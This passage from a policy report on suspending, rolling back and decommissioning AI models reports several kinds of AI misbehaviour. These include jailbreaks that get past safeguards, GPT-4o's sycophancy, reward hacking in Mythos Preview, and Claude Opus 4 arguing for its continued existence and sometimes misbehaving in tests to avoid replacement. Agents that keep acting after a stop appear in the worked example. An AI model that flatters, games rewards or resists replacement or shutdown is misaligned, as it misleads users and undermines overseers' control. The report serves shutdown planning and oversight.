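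The company also thought the government's standard was impossible to meet. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that any narrow bypass justified withdrawal would stop almost every new release. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, whereas in this case it had received only verbal evidence.

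Anthropic disputed the officials' version of events too. It said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem. A spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in the discussions about the jailbreak. A source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

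### How far the two cases meet

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's tests concerned what Amazon's method had produced, and some outside experts agreed with the company about that. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen the report through Anthropic, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. But officials were also worried about what a better bypass might produce from the same model. One told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Showing that a weaker model can find the same minor flaws does not address that concern, and Anthropic expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

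The government's argument also has a gap. If the danger came from the model's hidden abilities and the certainty that safeguards sometimes fail, it already existed on 9 June, when the government had known about the planned release and not objected. Amazon's report was new evidence only if it showed that the safeguards were weaker than officials had believed. Outsiders can't judge whether it did without the government's evaluation.

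### The conditions for return

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. Its letter of 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list of approved organisations had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, and they lasted another four days.

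For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to filter requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. The classifier also stopped more programming requests that were harmless. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users complained that it handled coding worse and refused basic biology questions.

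A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts may be accurate, since safeguards can be strong by the industry's standards and still fall short of what an agency demands for this model.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very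 low on the first criterion. It might score higher on ease of use, since it mostly involved asking the model to fix some code. A scale like this would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June.

### What the suspension did not test

Anthropic complained that the government was "recalling" its model, but customers had no copy of the weights to return. They had only sent requests to servers and received answers. Anthropic and its partners could therefore end access for everyone in an evening. Microsoft could not do the same with WizardLM-2 because people had already downloaded it.

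The withdrawal did not require anyone to find or erase copies of the weights, which Anthropic needed to keep so it could test its new safeguards and restore the service. A destruction order would have required finding every copy and proving it had been erased. For instance, any cloud provider that ran the model on its own servers would have had to search those servers and their backups, instead of just revoking customers' access.

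After the withdrawal, people could also still use what Fable 5 had already written for them, including code, descriptions of software flaws, and any collection of its answers large enough to train a student model.

### OpenAI's rollback of a flattering update

Anthropic had to offer a different model as a substitute, but in April 2025 OpenAI was able to return to an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update had made the model agree with users too readily. It endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

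Developers often train a chatbot by scoring its answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a new score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thought other changes in the update might also have contributed to the flattery, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

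The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it, even though user approval had partly caused the sycophancy.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm without changing the weights. It began the full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

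It therefore took about three days to notice the problem and one to replace the model. An instant rollback would have saved only about a day, but a test for sycophancy before the launch could have prevented the episode. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the delay affected many people.

#### Choosing the earlier version

OpenAI restored the version that the update had replaced. This was the obvious choice because that version had recently served the same users on the same systems, so the company knew how it behaved. But a version's record only covers problems that somebody has looked for. OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy before earlier updates either, so it could say that the previous version was more balanced but had much less evidence that it was free of sycophancy. If sycophancy had built up gradually over several updates,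 the previous version would have been the wrong one to restore.

Returning to an older version also gives up whatever the update improved. OpenAI had meant this update to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory and more recent information. Developers can reduce this loss by releasing changes separately, though OpenAI's experience suggests that they must still test the changes together.

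### Why GPT-4o was hard to retire

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had become attached to the model, whose manner the publication described as people-pleasing. So some users missed something close to the quality that OpenAI had tried to reduce in April.

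OpenAI (2026) gave a milder account. Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used this feedback to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 friendlier and to let users choose how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT should sound. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because these improvements were ready and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

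That percentage probably understates how much the model mattered to people who could choose it. OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, so if the figure counts all users, most of them could not have selected it. And if 100 million people used ChatGPT in a day, 0.1% of them would still be 100,000 people.

OpenAI gave subscribers about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT. Business and education customers kept the model until 3 April in Custom GPTs, the tailored assistants they had built on it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). At the time, OpenAI did not change access through its API, which connects the model to other companies' software, so GPT-4o was gone from ChatGPT but not yet decommissioned.

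The protests show why a developer may hesitate to withdraw a model even when it has a better one, since attached users will see the replacement as a loss. If a company has to withdraw a model because it is harming those users, for instance by encouraging their delusions, the people most affected may object the most. OpenAI could bring the old model back in August because it still had the weights. If it had destroyed them when GPT-5 came out, it could only have offered an imitation.

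| | Fable 5 suspension | GPT-4o rollback | GPT-4o retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The US government, against Anthropic's wishes | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Reason | A way past the safeguards | Flattery | Newer models and few remaining users |
| Time from launch to discovery | Two days until Amazon's warning reached the government | About three days | No new fault |
| Time to end access | 4 hours 38 minutes after the order, in Willison's log | About 24 hours | About two weeks' notice; nine weeks for business Custom GPTs |
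| Replacement | An older, less capable model | The previous version of the same model | A newer model |
| Main obstacle | No way to separate users by nationality | Keeping the service stable | Users' attachment and work built on the model |

### What usually leads an organisation to give up a system

These three cases come from two companies. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied a broader set of 40 systems that critics wanted organisations to abandon because of actual or possible harm. The systems included chatbots, face recognition, and programs that allocated welfare benefits or predicted crime. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place.

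The researchers reconstructed a timeline for each system and found six common phases. Critics discover the system or its harm, investigate it, and publicise their findings. They then argue with the owner, who decides whether to repair or abandon the system. The last phase is the system's "death", which includes whatever remains of it afterwards. The phases can overlap or repeat, and some cases skip a few.

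Owners chose to drop most of the abandoned systems, usually after widely publicized criticism. Oregon's human services department had spent four years trialing a program that screened reports of child abuse, then stopped using it two weeks after an Associated Press investigation. Complaints that companies settled privately were much less likely to end a system. Courts could force an unwilling owner to act, but this took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they reached a settlement.

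Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments used on people who often didn't know about them, because consumers could see the problem. Chatbots and other stand-alone products were easier to remove than programs that other processes relied on. When a court ruled against Arkansas's system for allocating care, for example, officials had to devise a new way of assessing people at short notice.

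Publicity may look more important in this study than it is, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation. Systems that an organisation dropped quietly, perhaps because they cost too much, had little chance of being included. The researchers also caution that the pattern may not hold for recent general-purpose AI.

OpenAI's rollback fits the pattern well because the product was a consumer chatbot, its users could see the fault, and its owner chose to act. The extra weeks for business customers fit the finding about dependence. In the very different Fable 5 case, the decisive complaint went privately from one chief executive to a cabinet secretary, and the government forced an unwilling owner to act in about a day. It could move that fast because it used an administrative letter and did not have to win in court first.

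In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, abandoning a system did not undo its effects. Owners rarely reconsidered the decisions it had already made. Britain's exam boards were an exception, replacing grades that an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments. The technology did not always disappear, either. After Los Angeles stopped using the crime-prediction program PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other police forces. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still had versions of the algorithms when the study came out.

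## Preparing for rollback and decommissioning before release

Anthropic could not sort Fable 5's users by nationality, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Both gaps existed before release, when the companies had more time to fix them. A developer can decide in advance who may stop a model, what will replace it and what will happen to its weights.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

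The broadest evidence on stopping AI systems comes from Perez, who studied 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified what had stopped each system and, if nothing had, whether somebody could have. Perez settled their disagreements by applying rules fixed in advance and judging some cases himself. He excluded incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

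Companies' own decisions accounted for 76 of the 241 stops, agency orders for 58, court orders for 41, and cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers for 34. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch.

In 340 of the cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, which Perez classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126. For agents, which act over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

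The 80% figure does not mean that four in five dangerous systems are unstoppable, because the database collects things that went wrong and so probably misses many stops that prevented harm. Perez also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. For example, if somebody makes and publishes a fake video in a minute, switching off the generator the next day does not count.

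The finding about missing legal authority is weaker. A coding rule classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, and both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. The two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. The finding about agents has little to do with frontier models, since 23 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

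### What the law lets governments stop

Of the forty laws, standards and company frameworks that Perez examined, only seven contain a binding power or duty to stop an AI system or service: the EU AI Act, one California law, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when the system may return.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the only binding provision among them that applies to a general-purpose model itself. It lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. This definition does not mention erasing weights, so a recall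 would probably leave the provider's own copies intact, although some commentators read the power more widely.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. They decide for themselves whether the risks have reached that level.

American state laws mostly require disclosure. Those in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California and New York, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Perez points out that neither state's law lets an official switch the model off. The Californian law among the seven, which concerns labelling, requires a provider to revoke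 a licence within 96 hours if the licensee alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated.

Congress had several stronger proposals before it but had passed none by early December 2026. The table is based on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and, for the other three bills, on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

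| Bill | Who could block or stop a model |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a serious incident |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce Secretary, with emergency powers almost at once; most other measures would wait 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator, which would have to approve advanced models before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A new regulator, though without binding federal safety standards |

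Senator John Kennedy was also preparing a kill switch bill in September, but the Senate had no timetable for voting on it, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most useful of these for planning because it lists specific duties. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. After an emergency order, a company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, notify users, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would check by audit or inspection. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

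The Secretary could issue such an order only after a "covered incident". Examples include a model interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, so OpenAI might have argued that its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, did not qualify either. The drafters could prevent that argument by ending the exclusion as soon as a system leaves its test environment. The bill also sets no conditions for bringing a model back.

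### The plan

A company cannot rely on these laws for instructions on how to stop a model. The table lists eight preparations the company can make and rehearse before release.

| Preparation | Failure it prevents | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Name who may order a stop, and on what evidence | Staff wait for an absent executive or obey a forged order | Send the duty officer a realistic report at night, then a fake government order |
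| Keep the lineage record current | The company stops one model but leaves its fine-tuned versions running | Choose a dataset at random and find everything made from it within a day |
| Limit the copies of the weights | A forgotten copy survives a destruction order | Search all storage and compare the count with the record |
| Test an earlier version and reserve computers for it | Customers lose the service, or the replacement collapses under the load | Move one region's traffic to it at the busiest hour |
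| Make agents' credentials revocable | Agents keep acting after the model stops answering | Stop a group of agents, then check the logs of the services they use |
| Put deletion duties in cloud and customer contracts | A partner keeps the weights or a model derived from them | Ask each partner to delete a harmless file of the same size and document the deletion |
| Arrange notice to dependent services | A customer's program crashes or switches models unnoticed | Send the shutdown message to customers' test systems |
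| Write the conditions for return | The company resumes too early, or nobody can end the suspension | Plant a fault in a test version and have the team assemble the evidence for its return |

#### Authority and evidence

A short pause does less damage than a long withdrawal, so it should require less evidence. The engineer on duty could pause the model for six hours after one credible report of serious harm, and two executives would then have to extend the pause or end it. The fixed limit makes it easier for the engineer to act, because a mistaken pause would last hours instead of days.

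People with the power to stop something may not use it. In February 2026 a man fell and was trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station. As Perez recounts, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Engineers who have never used a stop procedure may hesitate too, especially if it will interrupt service for millions of customers.

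Reports have to reach the person who can act on them. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it announced a team to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. A plan should also accept evidence from customers and outside testers, because the developers have an interest in keeping the model running. Evidence from the company's AI tools can also be unreliable. Perez quotes Anthropic's safety policy, in which the company anticipates AI systems that do much of the risk analysis and may be capable of obscuring evidence.

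An attacker could forge an order to shut down a competitor's service. The duty officer therefore needs a verified telephone number for each authority that might order a stop, and should call back to confirm the order before acting.

#### Records and copies

A company can keep its lineage record current by configuring its training software to save a checkpoint only after someone has registered it. The storage system can enforce the limit on copies by requiring approval for each new one. The limit matters because a search is much less likely to miss a copy when there are only a few.

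#### Why an earlier version may not be safe

Rolling back works only if the older model lacks the fault. The older model may share it because both versions learned from the same unlawful data, or because a weakness built up over several updates. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, the substitute for Fable 5, it reproduced the same attack demonstration. Switching to Opus 4.8 removed Fable 5's more advanced hacking skills, but not the specific behaviour in Amazon's report.

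An older version may also lack fixes that the company has made since. For example, engineers may have trained only the newer model to refuse a certain request, or designed a filter around the way the newer model answers. Attackers have had longer to find ways past the older model's safeguards.

The company should keep a list of the serious faults it has fixed since the earlier version and test that version for each of them, with the current filters in place. If the old model shares a fault, the plan needs another response, such as turning off one feature or suspending the service.

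A rollback is easier before customers depend on the model. Perez reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back part of Mythos Preview's training after discovering reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

Keeping an earlier version available is expensive. The cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). To limit the cost, a company could keep one earlier version ready for the first few months after a release, when it knows least about the new model, and run that version on a few servers until a rollback requires more.

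#### Stopping agents

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and uses tools to act on its answers, for example by sending emails or making payments. Perez lists six places where an agent can be interrupted: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Several companies may control these, and stopping one part may leave the others working. For example, if the developer switches off the model, the agent's program can still carry out instructions it has already received, or call a different model.

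The plan should therefore include revoking the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other services. Credentials that expire every few minutes unless the developer renews them are safer, because they stop working even if nobody revokes them. Each agent also needs an identifier that outside services can report. Hugging Face stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only four days later.

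Stopping a system suddenly can itself cause harm. In July 2013, a railway engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut down its engine, which cut the air supply to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. An agent that stops halfway through moving hospital records could also leave them in a dangerous state. The plan should specify which tasks an agent may finish, which it must reverse, and who takes over the rest.

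#### Partners and customers

A developer may need help from companies it does not control to roll back or decommission a model. When the Conficker worm spread in 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it. A participant quoted by Perez said the group could not force anybody to do anything, because people would quit. A contract, by contrast, can require a cloud provider to cut off access to a model within an hour, list its copies, delete them on request and supply its logs. Contracts with customers should also cover fine-tuned and distilled models.

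Time targets should run until the change has reached every customer, not just until an engineer starts it. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard, for example, requires developers to describe a rollback plan and how long the rollback takes to reach every endpoint.

Before release, the company should ask customers which services would become unsafe without the model. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments, during an AI interruption. A customer that cannot maintain that minimum without the model should not yet depend on it.

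#### Conditions for return

American aviation law offers a useful model. In March 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. It set no date for the aircraft's return and did not make that return depend on finishing the crash investigation. In November 2020, the agency lifted the ban after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

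An AI developer can write similar conditions in advance. Engineers should reproduce the fault, show that the repair stops it, and check that the repair has not caused new problems. Someone outside the team that built the model should repeat the tests, and a named person should approve the model's return. The company can bring it back for a small group of users first.

### Why open weights give up recall

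Most of this plan stops working once a developer publishes the weights, because the developer can no longer cut off users or move them to another version, as Microsoft discovered with WizardLM-2.

Legislation would not restore that control. The European Commission could order a developer to recall an openly released model, but the developer could not retrieve copies that others had downloaded. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown capability only for derived models that the developer controlled. The initial definition in the AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a system and offer it through a hosted service or something similar. A company that only published weights would probably fall outside that definition unless the Secretary widened it.

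A developer should therefore treat the release of open weights as permanent. It should assume that some users will train away the safeguards and that any fault it discovers later will remain in downloaded copies. If a plausible fault would require it to recall the model, it should not publish the weights.

The company can gather better evidence by hosting the model for several months first and publishing the weights only if no such fault appears. Hosting will not reveal what people could do by fine-tuning the model, so testers should try fine-tuning it separately. A dispute about the training data is another reason to wait, because a later destruction order could not remove other people's copies. For a small model whose worst uses would do little damage, the benefits to researchers and other developers may justify losing the ability to recall it.

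### Archiving or destroying the weights

When a developer retires a model, it must decide whether to keep the weights. Anthropic has promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it will preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly and every model it puts to significant internal use from November 2025 onwards. Its customer guide, *Model deprecations*, repeats the commitment and adds that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again.

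Archiving lets researchers compare old models with new ones and gives investigators a chance to reproduce an old failure. It also lets a company restore a model that users miss, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Anthropic also gives a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid being replaced. The company hopes models will find retirement less concerning if it treats them differently. The commitment cites no test of whether preserving weights changes a model's behaviour, so this benefit is uncertain.

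The company's most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. If they do, archiving a model could let the company act on those interests later, which destroying it would rule out. Anthropic interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a model. Such answers are weak evidence of a model's interests, because training shapes what a model says about itself. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3, which left service on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process.

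In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. Perez describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as commitments to delay or withhold development or deployment in some circumstances. These commitments do not settle whether a retired model's weights are kept or deleted.

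Anthropic's commitment does not say how many copies the company will keep, who may use them, or who will look after them if it fails. The commitment makes no exception for a destruction order, though a public promise would not excuse the company from obeying one. It also does not cover every checkpoint, so the company can still delete intermediate versions.

Destroying a model protects against theft and may be legally required. The risk of theft usually declines with time, because a thief gains less from an old model once better ones are freely available. But private information in the weights may be just as harmful ten years later.

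| Situation at the end of service | What to do with the weights |
|---|---|
| The model is lawful and poses no special danger | Archive two encrypted copies in different places |
| Investigators or a court still need it | Keep a sealed copy until a fixed review date |
| A court or regulator has ordered destruction | Destroy every copy once any duty to preserve evidence ends |
| The weights expose personal data and the company cannot fix this | Destroy them, unless the law requires a sealed copy |
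| The model has dangerous abilities that no public model matches | Keep one sealed copy if the company can protect it; otherwise destroy it |

### A worked plan

Larkfield, an invented company, is about to release Tern 4, a general-purpose model that it will run on its own servers and through one cloud partner. The service will receive 8,000 requests a second at its busiest, and customers will run about 5,000 agents on it.

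The fallback is the previous version, Tern 3. A server can answer ten requests a second with Tern 4 but only eight with Tern 3, so Larkfield needs 800 servers to handle 8,000 requests a second in normal service and 1,000 after a full rollback. It reserves another 200 servers that normally train new models, and it can pause that training in an emergency.

Larkfield has fixed 14 serious faults since it released Tern 3. With the current filters, Tern 3 passes the tests for 12 of them. It fails the other two because it obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages. If Tern 4 develops a similar fault, Larkfield will turn off web browsing instead of rolling back to Tern 3.

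The company allows eight stored copies of Tern 4: a master, an offline backup, one in each of three regions, one for its testers and two at the cloud partner. Servers may hold the weights in memory but may not save them to disk. When Tern 4 retires, Larkfield will archive the master and the backup, and destroy the other six.

Three weeks before release, Larkfield rehearses a stop in one region, with simulated traffic and 600 agents that belong to early customers. It measures all times from the first report.

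| Step | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The duty officer checks the report and orders a stop | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Tern 4 refuses new requests | 30 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Larkfield revokes the agents' credentials | 30 minutes | 26 minutes |
| All agents stop acting | 30 minutes | 48 still active after an hour |
| Tern 3 carries the region's full load | 60 minutes | 52 minutes |
| The cloud partner confirms that it has cut off access | 60 minutes | 95 minutes |
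| A search accounts for all stored copies | 8 copies within 24 hours | 8 copies after 17 hours |

The cloud partner was late because the contact on Larkfield's list had changed jobs. The problem with the agents was more serious. Larkfield's dashboard showed that it had revoked all 600 sets of credentials, but the customers' email and payment logs showed 48 agents still working. Their owners had given them keys issued by the outside email and payment services, which Larkfield could not revoke, and had programmed them to switch to another company's model if Tern 4 failed.

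If the same share, 8%, of all 5,000 agents kept running after a real stop, there would be 400 of them. If each acted once every two minutes, they would take 12,000 actions in an hour.

Larkfield now requires customers to keep such keys in a gateway, a server that every agent's action must pass through. It also changes its contracts so that an agent needs its owner's approval to switch to another model during an emergency stop. In a second rehearsal, the gateway blocks all 600 agents within 22 minutes. Five of them stop after charging someone but before recording the payment. Larkfield then has the gateway send each agent's owner a list of unfinished actions, and postpones the release until it has rehearsed this step too.
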